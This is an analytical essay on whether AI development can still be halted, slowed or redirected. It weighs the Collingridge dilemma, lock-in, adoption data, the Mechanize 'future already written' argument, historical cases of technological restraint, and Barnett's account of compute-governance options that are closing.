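# Whether advanced AI development can still be steered, and what non-experts can judge about it

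## What it would mean to change the course of AI, and how far AI has spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as reasoning, writing and making decisions. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the 1950s, but most people encountered it only after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT and its rivals run on general-purpose systems called models. People in the field use the term "frontier models" for the most capable ones at any given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models.

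As AI has spread, governments, companies and voters have begun to argue about whether anyone can still change its direction or pace. Some think competition has already made this impossible. Others think change is possible now but will not be for long, and still others think societies steer a technology throughout its life. Most of the people who would have to decide, including legislators, judges and voters, have no research-level knowledge of AI, and it is unclear how much of the question they can judge for themselves.

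### Halting, slowing, redirecting and repairing

A course correction is a deliberate change in how people develop or use AI. People who argue about whether one is possible often mean different things by it. Halting AI means stopping the development of more capable models, in one country or everywhere. Slowing it means letting development continue at a lower pace, for instance by making companies wait and test between models. Redirecting it means changing what developers build, or what their customers may do with it, whether or not the pace changes. Repairing means dealing with harm from a system already on the market.

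Any of these may be feasible when another is not. If a government ordered every large data centre on its territory to stop training new models, the halt might succeed completely and still repair nothing, because thousands of people may have downloaded an earlier model and can go on running it. Two rival companies that each refuse to halt while the other carries on might still both agree to slow down, for example by accepting a two-month delay that sets them back equally.

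Ireland cannot halt or slow the American and Chinese laboratories, but it can decide whether its hospitals and welfare offices use their products, and on what terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), by NESC, the council that advises the Irish government on economic and social policy, starts from this premise. It argues that a small, open economy can shape the technology rather than merely absorb it. Finally, repair may not require government action. A company that finds its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can replace the faulty version on its own servers overnight, even if the rest of the industry changes nothing. The claim that it is too late to change course is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which change they mean.

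### How companies make and distribute a frontier model

Much depends on the physical process of AI development. It starts with compute, the processing power that developers get from specialised chips. They install these chips in data centres, by the tens of thousands or more, and run a neural network on them. NESC describe such a network as layers of connected nodes, where the output of one layer is the input of the next. Every connection has a number, its weight, which determines how strongly one node affects another.

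The network's weights start out random, and its output is gibberish. To train it, the developers' software feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, the developers reward good answers and completed tasks, and adjust the weights again. Nobody writes the finished model's rules by hand, which is one reason nobody can simply read them.

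All this produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer passes the user's text through the weights and produces a reply one token at a time, without changing the weights. A model can look things up, but NESC points out that its internal knowledge stays fixed unless developers retrain it.

Training and inference differ enormously in cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference about two per weight for each token of the reply. Take a model that its developers trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a reply of 1,000 tokens. The number of weights cancels out, and the ratio is

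(6 × 20 trillion) ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 60 billion.

One training run uses as much compute as 60 billion such replies. This is why only a few organisations can train a frontier model, while someone with far fewer chips can run one if they have a copy of the weights.

Who gets a copy is therefore an important choice. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. The company can monitor use, turn customers away, and change or withdraw the model. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately, and train further, including to remove the safeguards.

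These steps differ in how far anyone can undo them. Owners can switch chips off, and governments can restrict the sale of new ones. A developer can stop a training run and lose only the time and money spent on it, and can delete the weights afterwards if no copy has left the company. It can also withdraw a model from its own servers, though customers will have to rebuild any products that depend on it. Publishing the weights or a training method can't be undone, and theft of the weights has the same effect as releasing them. How much control over chips can make up for this depends on how much compute a given ability requires and how closely open-weight models follow the most advanced ones.

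### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

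The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki gives the example of the internet, which began as an American defence project and became a means of spreading information freely. For years many people expected only good to come of that. The problem became obvious when governments and others used the internet to spread disinformation, but by the time a technology's problems are obvious, the early choices about it may have hardened into norms, market positions and regulation.

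Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, divide Collingridge's argument into assumptions about time, knowledge and power. These are that a technology has an early and a late phase, that its effects become known in the late phase, and that outsiders can shape it in the early phase. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that these assumptions hold for modern research. They argue that so much of it now starts from a stated purpose that people can debate the purpose before any effects are known. They also complain that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late".

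That complaint matters a good deal for AI, because whether it is early or late depends on what is being dated. The field is seventy years old, ChatGPT is four, and the newest frontier model may be a few weeks old. An individual model can be early in its life while the industry that produced it is well established. Someone who wants to change how developers test their next model faces a quite different version of the dilemma from someone who wants to end the training of large models altogether.

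Collingridge did not think the position hopeless. He proposed favouring decisions that are cheap to reverse, and he measured this by "control cost", the cost of correcting a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied these signs to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems and the American space shuttle, among others.

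AI fits this list only in part. Data centres are much like Collingridge's power stations, since they are expensive and depend on specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But developers release new models every few months and can replace a hosted model in a day. By Collingridge's measure, control cost is therefore high for the data centres and fairly low for the models, except those with open weights.

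### Path dependence and lock-in

Social scientists speak of path dependence when earlier choices narrow or bias later ones, and of lock-in when an earlier choice has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. In his 1989 work on lock-in, the economist Brian Arthur showed how a market can become locked in without anyone intending it. Genus and Stirling connect this work with Collingridge's.

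A simple version of Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and a line of adopters who choose one after another. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each gets a benefit of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every person who has already adopted the one they pick, because a popular technology has more suppliers and more people who know how to use it. At first everyone picks the technology they prefer. But they arrive in random order, and sooner or later one technology, say A, is more than 20 adopters ahead. Its bonus is then more than 2 points larger, so everyone who follows does better with A, including people who prefer B. A wins because of the order in which people happened to arrive, even if B would have served them better in the long run.

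Sunk costs are one of several ordinary things that act as that bonus. Money already spent should not logically affect a decision, but using a finished data centre costs less than building an alternative, and its investors want a return. OpenAI forecast in July that it would burn $25 billion in cash during 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Collingridge described a related trap among electricity planners, the "hedging circle". They forecast generous growth in demand and built for it, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the forecast came true. Something similar could happen with data centres. Inc. Russia (2026), reporting on payments by American companies that use the financial platform Ramp, said the average price of processing a million tokens fell 21% in a single month, while use grew faster than spending. These figures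 are consistent with a hedging circle, but cheaper computing would produce them without one.

Habit also makes the course of AI harder to change, though less visibly. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that three-quarters of students aged 16 and over use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Many of them will have learned to write and study with it, and will expect to have it at work.

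AI is also spreading through standards and connections between systems. OpenAI now sells personal agents, called dots, that act without waiting for a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes how they connect to a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with stored passwords, and pay through a service that OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Each link is useful, but it is also one more thing to replace if the user or a regulator later wants to remove the agent.

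Organised interests may be the strongest of these forces, since they push back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed small firms in 2026, and 78% of those using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, as reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The figure is evidence of dependence, but it is also the sort of figure a lobby collects to support its case. Collingridge also worried about experts whose work serves the large organisations that commission it, and about fields in which one authority dominates. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

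Collingridge thought that when firms or states all race to improve the same design, they stop exploring others. Shen extends this point to lawmaking in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* (2026). States that treat AI as a contest for security and advantage write their laws to win it, which makes it harder for them to learn from one another's rules.

Lock-in makes change harder but not impossible, and people sometimes change course despite it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually displaces human control, Jedlička (2026) treats lock-in as one of several social forces, along with public mobilisation, and expects their combined pressure to make the path of AI branch, jump or even reverse. It also matters whether people are locked into one supplier or into AI in general. Dependence on one supplier seems weak so far,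 since OpenAI's main rival for business customers, Anthropic, overtook it in revenue during 2026. There are also figures on dependence on AI in general.

### The spread of AI at the end of 2026

At the start of December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million three years earlier, and over 100 million people were paying for it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat put OpenAI's revenue at that time at $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic's at $17 billion. OpenAI had announced in July that it had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users that month, as PYMNTS reported.

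Surveys put the share of businesses using AI anywhere from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because they question different groups. The U.S. Census Bureau samples employers of every size and counts a shop with three staff the same as a bank. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The share was 24.2% in the survey that closed on 1 November, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share around the turn of the year at 18% when all firms count equally and 32% when they are weighted by number of employees.

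European statisticians leave out the smallest firms and get higher adoption rates. In Germany, 37% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year before, according to Presse Augsburg's *Immer mehr Unternehmen nutzen KI* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 73%. In Finland, 55% of firms used AI, a rise of 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The highest figure, 86%, comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, but it surveyed alumni of its own programme for small businesses, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) cautions that the result describes only them.

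Changes in survey wording also make it harder to compare AI use over time. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes two such changes. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking about any business function, so earlier and later answers are not directly comparable. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The wording stayed the same between those two changes, and from February to October 2026, use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% to around 40%.

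AI use is widespread and growing quickly, but it is much less clear that most companies use it heavily. Of the Goldman Sachs respondents who used AI, only 18% had fully built it into their core operations. Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 American companies. Inc. Russia gives their median spending on AI in October 2026 as $16.32 per employee per month, against $10,200 among the 1% of companies that spend most. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the companies account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group. Many of them are technology firms, financial firms and start-ups, and engineering departments account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can trace to a use. A sudden loss of access would hit these firms very hard, while the typical company in the sample would lose something it spends little on.

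AI's economic effects have been slow to appear. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. The survey dates from the start of 2026, which is old for this field, and it covers only what executives notice in their own firms. But if it is roughly right, AI poses a difficult form of Collingridge's dilemma. Firms are coming to depend on AI before the people running them can see its economic consequences, and a government that waits for those consequences to appear will miss the period when most firms could still change course easily.

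## The view that the course is already fixed

Some people think nobody can change the course of AI because technology develops by a logic of its own. Historians and philosophers call this view technological determinism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a simple version of it in 2019 when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible." The newsletter Obsolete quotes this remark in order to dispute it. In a more careful version, competition makes the technology spread. People can refuse a powerful technology, but they'll lose ground to those who accept it, so in the long run it spreads anyway.

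This belief already affects policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines hearings on AI that the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of proposals to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings* argues that belief in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier, because there is no point in debating whether to stop AI if it can't be stopped. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same belief in essays by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes AI as a faster way to reach a place where humanity was already going.

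AI companies benefit when people believe that AI's course is already fixed, but the belief may still be true. Fisher (2025) argues in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about the future of AI are mostly about how technology changes in general, and much less about the machines themselves. If so, it is reasonable to test the belief against history.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case that the course of AI is already fixed in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. Fortune reported that all three came from the research group Epoch AI.

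Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that each invention depends on earlier ones, as electric light depends on generators. They call this structure a tech tree, and argue that people discover it rather than design it, because independent inventors so often make the same invention at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

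Societies that had no contact also developed similar techniques. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax collectors, and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find whatever their culture.

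The essay then deals with apparent exceptions. Countries have restrained nuclear power, but only because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning looks like a real exception only because a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so nobody has yet had much reason to pursue it.

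AI, by contrast, could raise productivity in every kind of work, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the hope that companies will build AI only to assist workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that somebody will build the robots, and that the rest of us can only speed this up or wait. They also argue that full automation would be good, which is a separate claim because something inevitable can still be bad.

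The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's point-by-point reply, emphasizes this invitation and compares the founders to John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but still preached to convert people. The comparison is funny but weak as an objection, because the founders say that people can hasten the outcome, and they need staff to do that. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI intended to keep people economically useful.

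### Whether inventions arrive on schedule

A list of coincidences shows that independent invention happens, but not that it happens often. The economist Matt Clancy looked for rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, someone else would get to the result first in about 2.5% of projects. A study of research on protein structures between 1999 and 2017 found a similar rate, 2.9%.

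Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, then considers what would happen if the original researcher gave up. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea. The chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

If an idea has a 3% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years is 54%. So for most ideas, no one else is about to make the discovery. But important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%.

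Brian Potter, who writes about the history of engineering, found much higher rates by looking only at famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described the idea in workable form or tried to build it, and in 72 cases, more than one person succeeded or came close. Potter took his list from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, so it leaves out anything that many people could have invented but nobody did.

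Advanced AI is such a conspicuous goal that Barnett and colleagues are probably right that a single company can't prevent it by abstaining. That is a much narrower conclusion than the one they draw. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would still have had one to sell, whereas a congressional ban would have applied to both of them. Simultaneous invention is evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but it is hardly evidence about what one government, or several acting together, can prevent.

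### Whether separate societies converge

The essay lists the wheel among the inventions that civilisations developed independently of one another. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but packed loads on their backs.

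This refutes the claim that certain techniques must appear at a given stage. It gives less support to Drago's view that societies can steer technology. There's no sign that anyone in Mesoamerica decided to do without carts, and overlooking a technology is different from restraining it. The outcome rather favours the determinists, since wheeled transport still reached Mexico with the army that conquered it.

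A determinist might add that ancient societies are a poor guide to industrial ones. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, replies in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a principled way to decide which societies count, though he grants that recent ones probably teach us more. Wars have cut modern scientists off from each other too, so there is recent evidence as well. In the First World War, according to Clancy, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and each year the two sides' research topics drifted further apart. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans had barely entered. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on the kind of problem that had defeated him for 20 years.

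So even modern societies diverge quite quickly when they lose touch, but mostly in the details. Both sides in the Cold War built reactors, rockets and computers, sometimes with the help of spies.

### "Eventually" and "at this pace, in this form"

Clancy's conclusion in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* fits this evidence well. He thinks policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of new technologies, but that the major ones tend to arrive eventually in some form.

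The Mechanize essay conflates these claims. It begins by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses. Later it concedes that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This concession matters more than the essay acknowledges. Someone who accepts it has given up only on stopping AI permanently, and can still hope to slow it, redirect it or repair the harm it does. Even a temporary delay is useful, because it eases Collingridge's dilemma by giving people more time to learn about the harms.

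AI's history suggests that its timing was never fixed. Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the neural networks behind today's models may have arrived decades late, because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach based on symbols and explicit rules. Drago gives examples of choices that sped AI up. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the type of network most language models use, instead of keeping it secret. Donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit, without expecting a return. Drago says such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the choices would have mattered a great deal even if they brought it only five years closer.

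People can also influence the order in which technologies are invented. Drago sees no technical reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. *Preparing for launch*, from the American think tank IFP, similarly argues that the government should speed up defensive and beneficial uses of AI. It cites nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA as technologies whose path the United States has changed before. Those examples all involve pushing a technology forward, which is usually easier than holding one back.

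### What restraint has cost, and how anyone checked it

The technologies in the essay's examples of failed restraint (British machinery, encryption and the printing press) already existed when governments tried to contain them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies such precedents, argues that regulators find it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop the spread of one whose designs already exist. For AI, this means that smuggled designs and copied software are good precedents for open-weight models but poor ones for a frontier model that nobody has trained yet.

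There are also more cases of restraint than most people realise. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, though many still need closer study. He thinks people overlook such cases because unbuilt technologies leave little trace, and because those who hear of one tend to assume it would never have worked. He admits that this assumption is sometimes right. Many projects also ended because of money, infighting or political upheaval, so an abandoned technology is not necessarily evidence of a wise decision.

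The case closest to a deliberate pause by researchers involved recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, and later relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by some months, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

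No inspectors checked whether foreign laboratories were observing the pause. Few people could do the experiments, many of them knew each other, and most depended on public money. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are companies with investors to repay, so a request from respected colleagues would influence them less. The precedent is encouraging for a short pause that leads to rules, but it offers little evidence about whether developers would give up a technology.

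Scientists have held back from human cloning for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and there are no international inspections. Gene editing, a related technology, shows how weak these checks are. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before their birth. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born.

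Barnett and colleagues have a strong reply. Almost nobody loses anything by giving up cloning, apart from some people who can't otherwise have a genetically related child, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait twenty years or more for the results. An AI company can earn money from a new model the week it comes out. Cloning is therefore good evidence that moral revulsion can hold back a technology with little immediate use, but not that it can hold back AI.

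Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that most were abandoned. Nine states had the weapons when he wrote, so at least 22 programmes, or about 70%, ended without a lasting arsenal. These states have gone without the most powerful weapon in existence, in many cases for half a century or more. Some had a substitute of a kind, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which fits the Mechanize theory better than Mechanize seems to have noticed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, international inspectors visit declared sites and account for nuclear material, but they discovered Iraq's secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

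The history of nuclear weapons suggests that someone will build a decisive technology, but not everyone will. The United States built the bomb in 1945, and the leading powers have never given it up. Countries can forgo a bomb more easily than AI because a bomb makes no money. But making a bomb requires rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip.

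For nuclear power there are estimates of the cost. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how American regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Builders then started almost none for 35 years. AI Impacts supposes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity could have cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal, and that it could have replaced coal for a fifth of American supply, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. The money forgone is then

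800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

The switch would also have prevented about 20,000 early deaths a year from coal smoke. These are upper estimates, because they are based on replacing all the coal, and coal's share had fallen to about a fifth by 2022. If reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

Elsewhere, voters and politicians made the decision more openly. Italy shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, 94% of its voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. None of these countries had to check on the others, because a country can safely give up reactors even if its neighbour keeps them.

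Data centres are the part of AI most like nuclear power. Like reactors, they need permits and can attract local opposition that grows into a national movement. But a country that banned the training of models could still use foreign ones over the internet, just as a country that closes its reactors can still import nuclear electricity from France. The ban might stop training at home but have very little effect on the course of AI.

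### Whether AI is too useful to refuse

Nuclear power did have substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues say, though 20,000 deaths a year is a lot to accept for a substitute that works "about as well". Vaccine research is harder to reconcile with their argument. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding such trials during the Covid-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. The estimate is very rough, but the trials would plainly have brought large benefits quickly, and institutions still mostly avoided them.

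A likely reason is that the companies and ethics boards involved would have taken the blame for a dead volunteer without receiving much of the benefit. If so, whether a technology goes ahead depends less on its total value than on whether the people who decide can collect that value. Part of the Mechanize argument then still holds, because AI developers do collect value from what they build. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* compares AI with nuclear power, noting that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. The same reasoning suggests that a government might intervene by making developers pay for the harm their models cause, which would reduce what they gain by going ahead.

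Drago's most serious charge is that the thesis can't be falsified. Whether or not a technology arrives, the thesis's defenders can make the outcome fit by deciding afterward whether the technology gave a decisive advantage. This is fair to the essay as written, which never says how large an advantage must be or how long "eventually" may last. It doesn't count cloning as a counterexample, for instance, because only one generation has passed. But the thesis could be made testable by measuring in advance how much better a technology is than its nearest substitute and how soon it brings benefits, and then checking whether societies ever gave up the technologies that scored highest. Challenge trials would count against the thesis, and the great powers' refusal to give up nuclear weapons would count for it.

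Renewable energy is Drago's best positive example. For a long time wind and solar power couldn't compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, manufacturers learned to make turbines and panels cheaply, and wind and solar now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues could argue that this only confirms their point about substitutes, but it also shows that people can create a substitute on purpose, which the essay doesn't discuss.

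For AI, Drago's substitute would be tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. He thinks these could improve faster than autonomous agents because they would have more customers and quicker feedback. This is the weakest part of his reply. Agents were still clumsy when he wrote it, and they have become far more capable since. He also says little about what happens once an agent can do the whole job more cheaply, as in the room-cleaning example. Subsidies, taxes or rules about who must sign off on a decision might keep people in the work for longer, but that would depend on policy rather than the market he describes.

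Kriti Upadhyaya of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, defends a weaker claim in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* (2026). She thinks no one can stop AI because the economic and military incentives are too strong, especially when adversaries won't slow down. But she thinks governments can still shape it. She wants the United States and India to agree on capability levels that would trigger strict testing, to limit the use of powerful systems in sensitive areas, and to treat chips and data centres as strategic infrastructure.

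The historical record supports the second half of her claim better than the first. She mostly asserts that stopping is impossible rather than arguing for it, and her comparison of the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology weakens that claim, because many states gave up nuclear technology. She also wants governments to protect open-weight models, which she values for openness and competition, and to restrict systems that pass a dangerous threshold. These two aims are compatible only if systems are tested before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

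## The view that the course can be changed, but not for much longer

Many people who want to restrain AI believe that governments can still change its course, but that the means of doing so are disappearing, some of them permanently. For example, Upadhyaya's plan to restrict only the most dangerous models stops working once somebody publishes the weights of one.

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this view. Barnett (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI later if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. He doesn't try to show that they should restrain it today.

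### The kind of restraint at stake

Barnett starts from a draft treaty that he and his colleagues published in 2025. States that signed it would forbid any training run above a compute threshold. To enforce this, they would make owners move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where equipment would check for forbidden training. They would track new chips from the factory to those data centres, and restrict some research, such as work on training an equally capable model with less compute. They would also let their rivals verify all of this, since neither the United States nor China would hold back for long without knowing that the other was doing the same.

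People could keep using today's models, because Barnett doesn't consider them "catastrophically dangerous". He applies that term to any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, greatly help in building another model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that was harmless in itself but very good at AI research would count, so governments would have to act well before anybody built an AI that could attack people.

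Few governments now want anything like this. Barnett argues that milder aims need most of the same machinery. A government that only wants companies to train models more slowly, or with particular safety methods, still has to know who is training what and whether its rivals are racing ahead. He concedes that this matters less to a government content to rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports. So if the window he describes closes, the world loses the ability to halt or slow AI with much confidence. Many ways of redirecting it or repairing harm would remain, including Ireland's decisions about its own hospitals.

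### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would remove this option or make it much harder to take. He sorts them into four groups and grades each development by how hard it would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chips | |
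| Thresholds | | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Development of one; release of one; release of one that can run itself |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. This could change. Smugglers and small buyers could scatter chips so widely that nobody can find them, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance. The number of missing chips matters more than the share, because 100,000 chips are enough for a very large training run even if inspectors have found 99% of the world's supply. New chips are easier to track, because new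 ways of making them have usually taken decades to mature. If states stop trusting the monitoring equipment, they can fall back on cruder checks, such as switching the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch, but that would also stop everyone from using existing models.

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models need large clusters to train. Developers could avoid it through distributed training, which splits one run among many small clusters that exchange data over the internet. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They could do much less about better training methods, because researchers can't unlearn how to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. A limit on training also doesn't cover techniques that make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each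 problem. Restrictions on research might slow all this down. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that officials could keep track of them, partly through regular interviews, but this would achieve little once AI systems did the research.

Barnett is most hopeful about the political group. Companies will lobby against restraint, and restraint will be harder on societies that depend on AI. Great powers may refuse to let inspectors into military sites, or their threats may not be convincing enough to deter cheating. Barnett thinks most of this could change if leaders became frightened. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. A war between the United States and China would be much harder to recover from, because it would end the diplomacy that any agreement needs.

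Everything in the table's last column is information, either knowledge of a method or a file of weights, and nobody can recall it once enough people have copies. By contrast, a determined government can still hunt for chips, though doing so has downsides, and politicians can change their minds. Barnett gives no probability for any of the 15 developments, and the grades are his own judgement, but this pattern makes the grades fairly persuasive. It also explains why he treats the development of a dangerous model as central. Eight of the other 14 developments can directly cause it.

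### How fast a threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until 10²³ operations are enough, a thousandth of that amount, is

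t = log 1,000 ÷ log r.

That gives 6.3 years when r is 3, and 1.7 years when r is 60.

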